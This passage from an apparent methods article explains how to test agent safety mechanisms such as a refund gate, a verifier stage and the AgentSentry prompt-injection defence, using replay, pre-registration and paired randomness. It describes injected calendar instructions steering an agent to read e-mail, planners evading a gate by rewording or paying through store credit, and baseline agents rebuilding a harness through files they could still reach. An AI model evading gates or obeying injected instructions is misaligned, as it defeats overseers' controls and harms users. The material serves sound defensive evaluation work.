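*AgentSentry*, the defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, also relies on replay, but it reruns the model from a saved state. Each time a tool returns something, it saves the agent's state and tests what the model would do next under four conditions, which combine two versions of the user's input with two versions of the saved tool result. The input is either the user's real request or a fixed question about whether the material contains instructions that try to direct the agent. The tool result is either complete or purified, with the suspected instructions removed by the software. Nothing the model proposes during these replays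 takes effect.

| | Complete tool result | Purified tool result |
|---|---|---|
| User's real request | What the agent is about to do | Whether it would still do so without the suspected instructions |
| Fixed question | What the suspected instructions would have the agent do | Whether that action disappears when they are gone |

The top row is a direct comparison of the kind described above, in which only the tool result changes and the user's request and the rest of the state stay fixed. If the agent's next action disappears when the instructions are removed, the action depended on them. *AgentSentry* raises an immediate alarm only if the action suggested in the bottom row disappears as well.

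In one published example, the user asked for help arranging a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to do something else. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the event. Both actions remained after purification, so the defence allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the user's unread e-mail, which the user had not requested. That action disappeared after purification, so the defence blocked it.

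These replays measure an effect on the next action, not on the final outcome, and a harmful influence may not be visible in any single action. In a test with longer tasks, 48 attacks tried to make the agent collect more information than it should before sending a permitted message. Seven succeeded against the full defence, and 43 succeeded when the researchers switched off the part that looks for a trend across three successive tool results.

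The researchers also tested a version that kept the whole diagnosis but ended the task at an alarm, while the normal version continued from the purified material. In 560 office tasks under attack, neither version let an attack succeed. But the normal version completed 92.3% of the users' tasks and the version that stopped completed only 55.4%, a difference of 207 tasks. Counting only blocked attacks would have made the two versions look equal. The result comes from one model, Qwen3-Max, and one family of attacks.

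### When frozen outputs are the wrong design

Comparisons with frozen outputs miss the effect of mechanisms that act before the planner writes its proposals. A filter on incoming e-mails or a rule in the planner's prompt works by changing what the planner proposes. Under POLIS's detailed rule, the agents made no forbidden attempts, but replaying identical proposals with and without the rule would show no effect. For such a mechanism, the arms of the experiment can share the e-mails but not the planner's output.

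Frozen outputs also miss any effect that comes from the agent knowing about the mechanism, such as deterrence. A second POLIS experiment isolated this kind of effect. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the system reduced every request above 30 to 30. The agents could see this limit in only one of the two arms. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise overall welfare, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 of 256 when the limit was hidden to 16 of 256 when it was visible. Both arms applied the same limit, so replaying one set of requests through both would have shown no difference. Seeing the limit led some agents to ask for more than they needed, which is the opposite of deterrence. The GAP benchmark detected no deterrence, but its measure could hardly have detected any.

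The third case is a mechanism that is valuable because it helps the agent recover, such as a gate that explains what was wrong so that the planner can correct it, or *AgentSentry*'s continuation from purified material. Replay can show whether the mechanism steps in at the right moments, but not whether the agent then finishes the task, finds another way to do harm or gives up.

### Replay first, then live runs

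For a mechanism like the refund gate, replay is the sensible first step because it takes little compute and chance has little effect on the result. The shop can then add live runs that start at the gate and, if needed, live runs that start from the e-mail.

1. Record the planner with the gate off and replay every proposal through both arms. If the gate misses obvious violations, repair it before paying for live runs.
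2. For each e-mail where the gate blocks something, restore the agent to the moment before the gate's decision and let it continue several times in each arm. Include a sample of e-mails where the gate blocks nothing, in case a side effect such as delay matters.
3. If the planner will know about the gate in advance, also run the whole agent from the e-mail in both arms, with the announcement in the gate's arm only.

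Each step adds one route by which the gate can affect the outcome. The second adds the planner's reaction to a denial, and the third adds the effect of telling the planner about the gate before it writes anything. Suppose the three steps show falls of 24, 19 and 22. Apart from chance, the planner's reactions to denials undid 5 of the prevented refunds, and the announcement prevented 3 more. If the shop ran only the third step, it would see a fall of 22 and might conclude that the planner hardly ever gets around the gate.

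When the live effect is smaller than the replay effect, the experimenter should read what the planner did after each denial. If the planner proposed the same refund in different words and the gate admitted it, the gate's rules need revising. If the planner paid the customer through another tool, such as store credit, the gate covers too few of the agent's actions. In either case, the shop could also limit retries.

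A live effect larger than the replay effect suggests that denials lead the planner to make fewer bad proposals afterward. It could also mean that the two arms started from different states, so the experimenter should check the hashes first. Differences on e-mails where the gate blocked nothing can't be reactions to a denial, so they must come from side effects, faulty isolation or chance.

A live run and a replay can contain the same number of wrongful refunds even when most of the refunds are different. Suppose the planner remembers denials from one e-mail to the next. It might get 5 of the 24 blocked refunds through on a second attempt, but after earlier denials, it might not propose 5 of the 6 that the gate would have admitted. The live run would then contain 6 wrongful refunds, the same number as the replay, and only a comparison of the individual e-mails would show that 5 of them were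 different.

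## What should be predicted before the run?

After a run, the shop could call almost any number of denials a success, by taking a high number as evidence that the gate catches a lot of fraud or a low one as evidence that it rarely bothers honest customers. Writing down a prediction before the run prevents this. If the shop predicts that the gate will deny 40 particular proposals and it denies only 15 of them, the result counts against the gate.

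Pre-registration means publicly recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents especially need it, because another run costs pennies and takes seconds, so researchers can keep changing the model, prompt or scoring until they get the result they hoped for. To measure how much such choices can change a result, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an earlier number influence an estimate. The versions differed in details such as the model family, the system prompt and the handling of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

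Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubted that registration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it so easy to search for a good result. Open code doesn't solve this problem, because it lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

For the refund experiment, the plan should specify the e-mails, the model versions, the full text of every prompt, the scoring program and how crashed runs will be handled. In Vaccaro's template, researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. Otherwise a team could try many versions and then register only the one that worked.

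### Differences, invariants and activation checks

The plan for the gate needs three kinds of prediction:

- An expected difference is something the gate should change, such as the number of wrongful refunds.
- An invariant is a quantity that must be equal across arms if the experimenter built the experiment correctly, such as the hash of each proposal.
- An activation check tests that the gate really ran in one arm and really did not act in the other.

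The experimenter should write down each prediction separately because the predictions can fail for different reasons. If the proposals differ between arms, a difference in refunds is weak evidence about the gate's effect. If the gate never ran, finding no difference in refunds doesn't show whether its rules work.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) strictly specifies what must stay fixed when testing whether a record of earlier errors makes an agent fail later. Its eight arms share the same saved state, user messages and tool results, and differ only in the text attributed to the assistant. Two arms contain byte-identical accounts of errors, and hashes confirm that only the wrapper stating their source differs.

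For activation, *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) requires each new mechanism to report every intervention once, through a recorder that the mechanism's own code may not replace. The mechanism must not report checks that found nothing to do, or report anything while it is switched off. Under this procedure, only these reports count as evidence that a mechanism acted. They correspond to the refund gate's denial records.

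A score can be high even when the mechanism never runs. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness for agents that play unfamiliar puzzle games. One version was supposed to let an agent restart a finished game and play a clean attempt for the score. But an earlier line of code blocked every restart of a won game, so the clean attempts never happened. The average score was still 96.51, 2.5 points higher than the previous version's. Wu found the fault by reading the event logs. After the repair, scores on two affected games rose from 84 and 92 to 100 in trial runs.

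The baseline arm can fail in the opposite way. In another of Wu's comparisons, the agents in the arm without the harness rebuilt it because they could still reach files outside their own folder. Wu therefore makes no claim about how much the harness contributed.

Passing an activation check doesn't show that the mechanism helps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. In one test environment, the agents changed their action in 88% to 95% of the cases counted, depending on the model, but safety improved in only 0% to 20%. The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be subtracted, but the guardrails influenced the agents far more often than they made them safer.

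### A prediction table for the refund gate

Suppose two employees read the 1,000 saved proposals before the run and label 60 of them wrongful. Of these, 40 break one of the gate's three rules. The other 20, such as a refund based on a false claim that a parcel never arrived, break none. The baseline arm has a gate that admits everything, and each arm has its own copy of the ledger. The shop decides it would accept losing at most 10 of the 940 legitimate refunds.

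| What the shop records | Baseline arm | Arm with the working gate | What a violation would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each proposal | Matches the record | Matches the record | Broken design: the arms did not process the same proposals |
| Hash of the starting ledger | Matches the snapshot | Matches the snapshot | Broken design: the arms started with different histories |
| Denial records | 0 | 40 to 50, including all 40 on the list | Any in the baseline arm: broken design, because the gate was not off. None in the other arm: inactive gate. Some of the 40 missing, or more than 50 in total: false claim about what the gate blocks |
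| Wrongful refunds executed | 60 | 20 | Fewer than 60 in the baseline arm: broken design. More than 20 in the other arm: false claim, if the gate was active. Fewer than 20: probably a broken design |
| Legitimate refunds executed | 940 | 930 to 940 | Fewer than 940 in the baseline arm: broken design. Fewer than 930 in the other arm: false claim that the gate spares honest customers |

The first two rows are invariants, the third is mainly an activation check, and the last two are expected differences. The shop should read the table from the top and, if a hash check fails, fix the experiment before interpreting any refunds.

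A result that is better than predicted also needs an explanation. The gate has no rule against the 20 false claims about parcels, so it should let them through. If the arm with the gate executes none of them, the two arms may be sharing a ledger. If the prediction were only "fewer wrongful refunds", this fault would look like a success.

The shop can also add the invariant that executed refunds plus denials equal 1,000 in each arm. If the sum is 985, 15 proposals crashed or disappeared, and the experimenter must not count them as refunds the gate prevented.

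Some of these predictions are much harder to satisfy than others. In a replay, almost any gate that blocks something will reduce wrongful refunds. A bad gate would fail the predictions about the list of 40 proposals and the limit on lost legitimate refunds.

### A pilot with four faults

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested one mechanism under a written plan after a first attempt had failed. The agent looks for security weaknesses in a training application, a program deliberately built with flaws for practice, and reports its findings. The mechanism is a verifier-and-acceptance stage, in which a second model checks each finding against the recorded evidence and ordinary code keeps rejected findings out of the report. Like the refund gate, this stage sits between a proposal and its consequences, though it prevents false reports rather than harmful actions.

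The pilot had 15 runs in five arms. One arm had every component, and each of the others lacked one. State carried over between the three runs in an arm. Moutesidis wrote the scoring rules after looking at the runs, and the first write-up called the main comparison clean. Moutesidis then had a language model review the pilot with instructions to break the result, and it found four faults:

- The scoring program was a set of keyword rules fitted to the titles of findings that these 15 runs had produced, and it labelled anything it didn't recognise as false. In 7 of the runs, it rejected a finding that another part of the system had recorded as real.
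- The measured benefit of the verifier depended on how the evidence reached the model that judged the findings. At first this judge received only a summary field, so it rejected findings whose proof was stored elsewhere. When Moutesidis supplied all the evidence, the arm with every component went from the worst score of the five to the best.
- Every run in the full arm had scored above every run without the verifier, but chance could easily produce this. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and 2 of them separate the groups completely. Five arms give ten pairs to compare, so one complete separation is what chance would produce on average, and the pilot had exactly one.
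- One arm's prompt told the agent that it was in a controlled arm of an experiment, which could have changed its behaviour.

The review also corrected a safety count. The pilot reported that none of its 15 runs had contacted a decoy machine on the network, but one run had no instrument to detect such contact, so the correct count was 0 out of 14. An activation check should therefore cover the measuring instrument as well as the mechanism.

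The pilot helped uncover several software defects. One was in a switch meant to turn off the agent's memory. The switch stopped the memory from saving new entries, but two other parts of the program still read the old ones, so an arm labelled as having no memory received everything from the earlier runs. A check for old entries in that arm's input would have caught this.

### Ten runs with the verifier and ten without

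Moutesidis used the pilot only to find things to repair. The next study compared two arms of 10 runs each, one that had the stage and one that skipped it. Runs from both arms were mixed in a random order fixed beforehand, and each started in a fresh container with no memory of earlier runs. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5. The two arms' prompts differed only in one sentence of configuration, and neither mentioned an experiment.

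The plan named each endpoint, or outcome to be measured, and its statistical test. It allowed Moutesidis to exclude a run only if the infrastructure failed before the run had properly started. No run met this condition. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the stage had no effect. The tests of suppression and precision count only differences in the predicted direction.

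| Endpoint | With the stage | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings suppressed before the report (median) | 2 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Findings rated less severe than their evidence supported (total) | 17 | 15 | 0.854 |
| Findings reported (median) | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.054 |
| Precision, the share of reported findings judged real (median) | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.0087 |
| Share of a list of known weaknesses found (median) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.158 |

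The study logged six deviations from the plan. Moutesidis found a fault in the masking of login details before the fourth run, but left it in place until the end because the plan fixed the software version and the fault affected both arms. The software also ran an unexpected extra sweep in both arms. One run briefly held more of the application's data than it needed. In another, a scratch file carried over from an earlier run despite the fresh containers and caused the agent to write to the wrong record, which Moutesidis corrected. A suspected connection to an outside service had not happened.

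The remaining deviation changed the prompts. In one run of each arm, the agent had modified every row of a database table instead of one row, so after run 11 Moutesidis added the same sentence to both prompts to prohibit this. The prompts therefore always matched between arms but changed partway through the study. In the log, the median number of suppressed findings with the stage was 2 before the change and 5 after it, and without the stage it was 0 both times, so the direction of the main result didn't depend on the new sentence.

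### Which endpoint carries new information?

The result with the smallest p-value in the table is the least informative. The stage exists to suppress findings, and almost nothing else in the system can do so, so the number of suppressed findings was almost certain to be near zero without it. The result serves as an activation check, confirming that the stage ran in one arm and not in the other. For the refund gate, the equivalent would be a highly significant difference in denials between an arm with the gate and an arm without it.

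Two runs without the stage still suppressed one finding each, because a different rule acted when the software saved the finding. Denial records should name the component that made each decision. Otherwise, an experimenter could see a finding suppressed by another component and wrongly conclude that the gate was not fully off.

Precision is more informative, because a verifier could suppress true findings as easily as false ones. The rise from 0.353 to 0.471 suggests that the verifier suppressed mostly false findings, although the scores with and without it overlapped. The worst run with the verifier scored 0.294, and the best run without it scored 0.476.

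Suppression may not explain the whole rise in precision. A typical run with the stage reported 16.5 findings, of which about 7.8 were real, and suppressed 2. If those 2 were false and had stayed in the report, precision would have been about 0.42, still well above 0.353. This arithmetic is rough because it combines medians, and a few runs suppressed 8 or 10 findings. But the agent ran from the start in each arm, so the difference may also include chance and changes in how the agent worked. For instance, the verifier twice made the agent supply an exact quotation before restoring a finding's severity rating. Replaying the same findings with and without the stage could separate the effect of the stage's decisions from the effect of the agent's reactions.

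The precision scores are also provisional. A language model from the same family as the agent judged the findings without knowing which arm they came from, and the study did not record the judging model's exact version. The planned independent test, a blind check by people, was still pending when Moutesidis published.

### The verifier or the rules?

The 20-run study switched off the verifier and the code that enforces its verdicts together, so it could not show which mattered. Moutesidis therefore registered a 40-run factorial design that combined the verifier on or off with the acceptance rules on or off, with five runs of each combination on each of two training applications. Nearly every finding on the second application was real, so the precision row below covers only the first.

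| | Neither | Rules only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings suppressed by the verifier | 0 | 0 | 11 | 18 |
| Findings suppressed by the acceptance rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision (median) | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| Share of real findings kept | 96.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| Share of false findings caught | 1.7% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.6% |

The acceptance rules suppressed nothing in any of the 40 runs. The verifier suppressed 29 findings, and the always-on basic checks suppressed another 5. Comparing the verifier alone with neither component gave p = 0.004 after correction for the two main tests. The study detected no interaction between the components (p = 0.72), though five runs per combination could easily miss one. In earlier drafts, Moutesidis credited the rules with part of the improvement, but later withdrew this claim. The rules still limit severity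 ratings, handle duplicates and leave a record that others can inspect.

The bottom row shows that even with both components, more than three quarters of the false findings reached the report. The pre-registered suppression test could not have revealed this, because it only checked whether the verifier suppressed anything.

The plan also contained a noninferiority criterion, which limits how much worse a mechanism may make the results. The full stage had to keep at least 90% of the real findings, with 95% confidence. It kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but the lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so it missed the criterion. If Moutesidis had chosen the criterion after seeing the data, 93.8% could easily have passed as a success. At least one real finding was lost because the software had masked part of its evidence, so the verifier could not find the exact quotation it required.

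These numbers also depend on a model's judgement. People have yet to check the same 561 findings, including the 34 the system rejected. The project comes from one independent researcher who tested their own system.

### The same action with a different record

A comparison can end in a tie if the experimenter predicts a difference only in the final action. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) studied agents that choose actions based on company policies. One version retrieved documents and chose an action with citations. The other added a step to judge which documents had authority over the case, and saved that judgement for later steps. Both used the same model, search query and document collection.

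Over five scenarios with three runs each, both versions chose the correct action all 15 times. But the version with the extra step gave sound citations in all 15 runs, while the direct version did so in only 9. In the other 6, the direct version relied on documents that did not govern the case, such as a research note with no authority. Anyone who scored only the actions would have concluded that the extra step had no effect.

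The 6 in 15 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the errors came from the same two scenarios in every run. The version with the extra step also made 21 model calls, compared with 15 for the direct version, so the extra computation may have helped. When Salas applied the step to every scenario instead of only those the agent had flagged, 2 of the 15 runs included a citation to a document that did not apply. Salas also chose and combined these experiments after seeing their results, and acknowledges that they were not pre-registered as one study.

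For the refund gate, the shop should predict each of the 40 denials and the reason for it. If the gate rejects a 41-day-old order as a duplicate, the order is correctly denied, but for the wrong reason, and the gate might let the next old order through.

### Comparisons that failed their own checks

An invariant is useful only if the experimenter accepts the consequences when it fails. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) studied a method that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal calculations. A side experiment tested whether the results depend on the model's token cache by reusing the cache between turns in one arm and recomputing it every turn in the other. The plan required both arms to contain exactly the same test items before anyone scored the main questions.

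Each arm completed 7,400 runs, but one contained 199 distinct items and the other 200, so the check failed. Pinto therefore left the main questions unscored and, as the plan required, did not treat the failed check as evidence that the cache makes no difference.

Pinto gave up 14,800 runs because of one item, even though the arms still had nearly all their items in common. If Pinto had relaxed the rule after the data came in, readers could not have known whether the results had influenced that choice. A better plan would state beforehand what happens to an item missing from one arm, for example that the experimenter reruns it in both.

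Salas had a similar check on a rule that sent cases to a person when required documents seemed to be missing. The rule had worked on Salas's own examples, but it stopped all 30 new synthetic cases, 23 that reviewers considered incomplete and 7 that were complete. This gave it an accuracy of 77%. It failed the test, which required success on both kinds of case, so Salas treats the later comparisons in that experiment only as diagnostic. The row for legitimate refunds in the shop's table also protects against accepting a rule that blocks everything.

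### What pre-registration does not fix

A registered prediction can be trivial. In another of Salas's experiments, a policy change affected one task out of six. The version that tracked dependencies repeated one task, while the comparison version was designed to repeat all six. Over three runs, the first version repeated 3 tasks and the second repeated 18. This result was to be expected from the design, so it confirms only that the software follows its specification. Researchers can test each prediction by asking what kind of plausible but ineffective gate would fail it.

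A fixed plan can also preserve scoring errors. Moutesidis froze a list of 20 known weaknesses before the study, but the list counted one weakness twice. Removing the duplicate lowered the share of weaknesses found from 0.25 to 0.211 with the stage, and from 0.20 to 0.158 without it. The difference between the arms hardly changed because the error affected both equally.

Sometimes the scoring program cannot return an unfavourable result. In Pinto's project, an autonomous AI system wrote the plans, ran the experiments and scored the outcomes, while Pinto set the direction and reviewed the work. Pinto later compared all 299 registered decision rules with the outputs that the project's code could produce. For two rules in the cache experiment, no code could return either of the outcomes named in the plan. Pinto had the missing code written, but the data were already known, so the scoring was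 no longer blind.

The shop can avoid this by testing its scoring program on invented results before the run. It could check that the program reports an inactive gate when the gate denied nothing, a broken design when a hash doesn't match, and a false claim when 50 legitimate refunds disappeared. Gringras's falsification tests had a similar aim. Running the program early also shows whether the planned statistics can be computed. In the 40-run study, the exact test that Moutesidis had registered for the interaction needed too much computation and was replaced by an approximation.

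Finally, a plan can't prevent a model from detecting which arm it is in. Moutesidis's prompts differed in one sentence, which told the agent that the verifier was off. Moutesidis found no sign that the agent exploited this, but could not rule it out. In the 40-run study, the software applied the acceptance rules without telling the agent, so the agent could see only the verifier's setting. Nguyen gave the arms neutral labels, which is a sensible precaution for file and folder names that an agent may read. In a replay of the refund experiment, the planner has already written its proposals, so a revealing label could affect only a gate that uses a model.

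## How is the mechanism's effect told apart from chance?

Even if every hash matches and the gate runs as predicted, the two arms of a live comparison can end with different numbers of wrongful refunds by chance, because the planner may write something different each time. A replay of fixed rules has no randomness once the planner has finished, but a different set of 1,000 e-mails would still give a somewhat different result. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the size of these chance differences, which shrink as the arms share more.

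### Why shared proposals make small effects visible

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. If A is the outcome for an e-mail in one arm and B is the outcome in the other, the variance of the difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two outcomes tend to be high or low together. If the arms run independently on different e-mails, the covariance is zero and the noise of both arms adds up. If the arms share proposals, a bad proposal raises the risk in both, and the shared part of that risk cancels when the experimenter subtracts one outcome from the other.

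Suppose the planner proposes an unauthorised refund for 30% of e-mails and the gate blocks 80% of those proposals. The agent then issues unauthorised refunds for 30% of e-mails without the gate and 6% with it. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance is 0.21 without the gate and 0.0564 with it. If the two arms run independently, the variance of their difference is the sum, 0.2664. If they share proposals, the difference is −1 for the 24% of e-mails where the gate blocks an unauthorised refund and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824.

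A weaker gate that blocks 10% of the unauthorised proposals lowers the rate from 30% to 27%. The variance is now 0.21 + 0.1971 = 0.4071 with independent runs and 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 with shared proposals, about 14 times smaller. The table also gives the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect) for 1,000 e-mails per arm.

| Share of bad proposals blocked | True effect | Variance, independent | Variance, shared | Standard error, independent | Standard error, shared |
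|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −24 points | 0.2664 | 0.1824 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | −3 points | 0.4071 | 0.0291 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |

The strong gate's effect is easy to detect with either design. The weak gate's effect of 3 points is hard to tell from chance when the standard error is 2 points, but clear when it is half a point. Sharing helps most when the effect is small, because the two arms then have the same outcome for nearly every e-mail.

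Sharing only the e-mails reduces the variance less than sharing the planner's proposals. Suppose half of the e-mails lead the planner to a bad proposal 60% of the time and the other half never do. If both arms receive the same e-mails but the planner runs separately in each, the variance for the weak gate is 0.2451. Sharing the e-mails removes about 40% of the variance, while sharing the proposals removes 93%.

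### Sharing the random numbers

In a live comparison, the arms can't share what happens after the gate's decision, but they may be able to share some of the randomness. Simulation researchers call this common random numbers. Adewunmi and Aickelin (2013), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*, explain that it aims to compare systems under similar conditions, so that any difference comes from the systems and not from random fluctuations. For example, if the shop's test software makes tools fail at random, both arms should face the same failures.

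Programs usually produce random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. Two arms given the same seed can still use different random numbers for the same event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic and a vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a random number to decide whether the vaccine protected each person, and this extra draw shifts every later number in the sequence. Recovery times and contacts then differ from those in the simulation without the vaccine. Each simulation is still valid by itself, but matching individual people across the two no longer makes sense.

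The same would happen if the gate drew a random number to select refunds for an audit. Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of the event instead of its position in the sequence. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) did this for an agent in a simulated back office. The key for each tool failure contained the tool, the record it was used on and the attempt number, but no free text, so an agent could not escape a failure by rewording its request.

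Researchers can also share the randomness used to generate language models' output. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the samplers of different models the same random numbers at each step. Two models with identical probabilities then choose the same token, so chance creates no difference between them. Each model still produces each answer as often as before, so the expected difference in their scores doesn't change.

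On computer science questions, this method needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same precision when comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The saving reached 75% for models that were more alike. The scores of very different models were essentially uncorrelated, so there was no saving.

Coupling can also change a ranking if models are evaluated by judging which of two answers is better. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. The last two columns show each model's average win rate against the others, with ties not counted as wins.

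| Model | Good answers to prompt 1 | Good answers to prompt 2 | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| Second | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| Third | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

The third model ranks first under independent generation, but the first model does under coupled generation. More samples would not resolve the disagreement, because independent generation also counts wins due to luck. In this example, the coupled ranking matches the order of the models' average success rates (70%, 69% and 69.5%). In a test with 500 real questions and GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with a compressed version of itself under independent generation, but came first alone under coupled generation.

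The shop's main outcome is a difference in rates, so coupling could reduce its noise without changing what it measures. A judge that picks the safer of two runs could give different results with and without coupling. Coupling also requires that the models share a token vocabulary and that the tester can access their token probabilities, which customers of hosted services often can't. Once the gate's error message leads the planner to write different text, the random number for the tenth token, for example, may no longer apply to a comparable choice, so coupling would probably reduce the noise less.

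Shared outputs can also reduce the work of scoring. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that when two models give the same response, its score cancels from the difference. After the researchers eliminated duplicates, skipping these scores removed 56% of the remaining scoring for one small model and 90% for another. If the shop's employees label outcomes by hand, they can skip every e-mail that both arms handled identically, unless they want to report the rate of wrongful refunds in each arm.

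### When pairing seeds does not help

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds. For wealth inequality under one objective, the estimated change was −0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis paired runs with the same seed, and −0.097 to 0.018 when it treated them as independent. The correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the objective and the outcome. If outcomes vary equally in both arms and their correlation is ρ, one paired run gives about the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ) independent runs, or ten runs for a correlation of 0.9.

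Pairing doesn't reduce the variance when the two arms' results are uncorrelated, and it increases the variance when they are negatively correlated, which could happen if the conditions that help one arm hurt the other. Sharma also expects little gain when much of the randomness doesn't depend on the seed. This is usual with hosted models. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, used seeds to fix the environment, but the hosted models' sampling stayed random.

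Nobody can be sure beforehand how much common random numbers will reduce variance. Adewunmi and Aickelin tested three variance reduction methods on simulations of a factory, a call centre and a distribution warehouse, and common random numbers failed to reduce variance in at least one of the simulations. They say the only way to find out how much the method helps is to repeat the runs without it.

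Sakib describes a small pilot for estimating how much pairing could reduce variance. The agent runs eight times under each of eight schedules of tool failures, and the "luck share" λ is the share of the variance in outcomes that the schedule explains. Pairing multiplies the variance of a difference by 1 − λ, so a luck share of 50% would halve it. The remaining variance includes the agent's own sampling and its reactions to particular failures.

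Pairing can also reduce the variance of one quantity while increasing that of another. In a constructed example from Sakib's work on training an agent with paired runs, the variance of reward differences fell by 9% while the variance of the training signal more than doubled. The shop would face a similar problem if it ran many e-mails under one schedule of failures. It would get a good estimate of the gate's effect under that schedule, but a poor estimate of either arm's general rate of wrongful refunds. The shop should use the same schedule in both arms of a pair and a new one for each pair.

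### What a rerun changes by itself

An agent may fail at a task and then succeed on a second try with nothing changed. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured this on web tasks using three systems of cooperating agents at temperature 0. They repeated 54 successful runs unchanged, three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

They also took 536 failed runs and allowed up to three plain reruns of each. At least one rerun succeeded in 6.9% of cases. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer succeeded in 4.3%, and adding a critic to review the answer succeeded in 3.7%. Someone who tested only the critic might have credited it with all of those successes, even though plain reruns succeeded more often. In one plain rerun, the system found no weather data, guessed the share of New Year's Eves in Chicago that were snowy, and was marked correct.

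Sharing the history reduces this instability. When Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and continued from there, the same failure occurred in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when they restarted the task. The difference was about 10 percentage points when they replayed two or three steps and 26 points when they replayed nine or more.

The shop would be misled in the same way if it reran only the e-mails that had ended in a wrongful refund, with the gate on, because some of them would end well when rerun even with the gate off. The placebo branch, here a new continuation with the gate off, shows how many of them would do so.

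### ReplayRCA and its placebo branch

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes the placebo branch in its score. The benchmark tests whether one model can repair another agent's failed run by changing a single action. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, send e-mails and correct the inventory. An ordinary program, rather than a model, judges the outcome by comparing the final state with the expected one.

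The diagnosing model reads the whole failed run and chooses one step and a replacement action. The benchmark then restores the state before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matches the recording byte for byte. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue five times. In the placebo branch, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate in the placebo branch.

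In one run, the agent calculated a customer's compensation but sent an incomplete e-mail about it. Seven of the 13 models each supplied a better e-mail, and all five continuations succeeded. One of the five placebo continuations succeeded, so each of these models scored 100 − 20 = 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of the five placebo continuations did, so it scored −60 points.

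Five continuations per branch give only a rough result for any one run. If an agent has an even chance of success, the success rates of two equivalent branches will differ by at least 40 percentage points about a third of the time. Canale and Soulis therefore averaged over many runs and removed those with unstable outcomes. They started with 78 systematic failures, where the agent had failed at least two of three separate attempts. For each one, they replayed the agent's own action at its first irreversible step five times and kept the run only if at most one continuation succeeded. This calibration left 62 failures.

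The baseline repeated the agent's original action at a randomly chosen step in each of the 62 runs. The agent then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Without a correction, all 27.7 points would have been credited to an intervention that changed nothing. Subtracting the placebo branch brought the score to −0.6.

The 13 models' causal repair scores were between 2 and 12 points lower than their raw success rates. This correction is smaller than the 27.7% that the paper describes the placebo as removing from every score. The models often chose late steps, where the mistake had probably already happened and the agent was less likely to recover without help. The correction still affected the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the fourth-highest raw success rate (53.2%) but came ninth for causal repair (42.3 points).

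The scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7, with confidence intervals of about 10 points on either side. None of the 78 pairwise differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the order of the models is not a reliable ranking. Canale and Soulis add that the lack of significant differences doesn't show that the models are equally good.

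A second test was closer to a safety gate. A supervisor model monitored each run and could replace one irreversible action before it happened, without knowing whether the run would fail. Five supervisors were tested on the 62 failures and 25 successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 45.2 points when it read the failed runs afterwards, but 30.6 as a live supervisor. The 14.5-point difference remained significant after correction for the four models that took both tests, partly because the comparison used the same 62 runs. The results come from one simulated environment, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

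### Two hundred live pairs

Suppose the shop runs 200 e-mails live, once with the gate off and once with it on. The table counts the e-mails by what happened in each arm.

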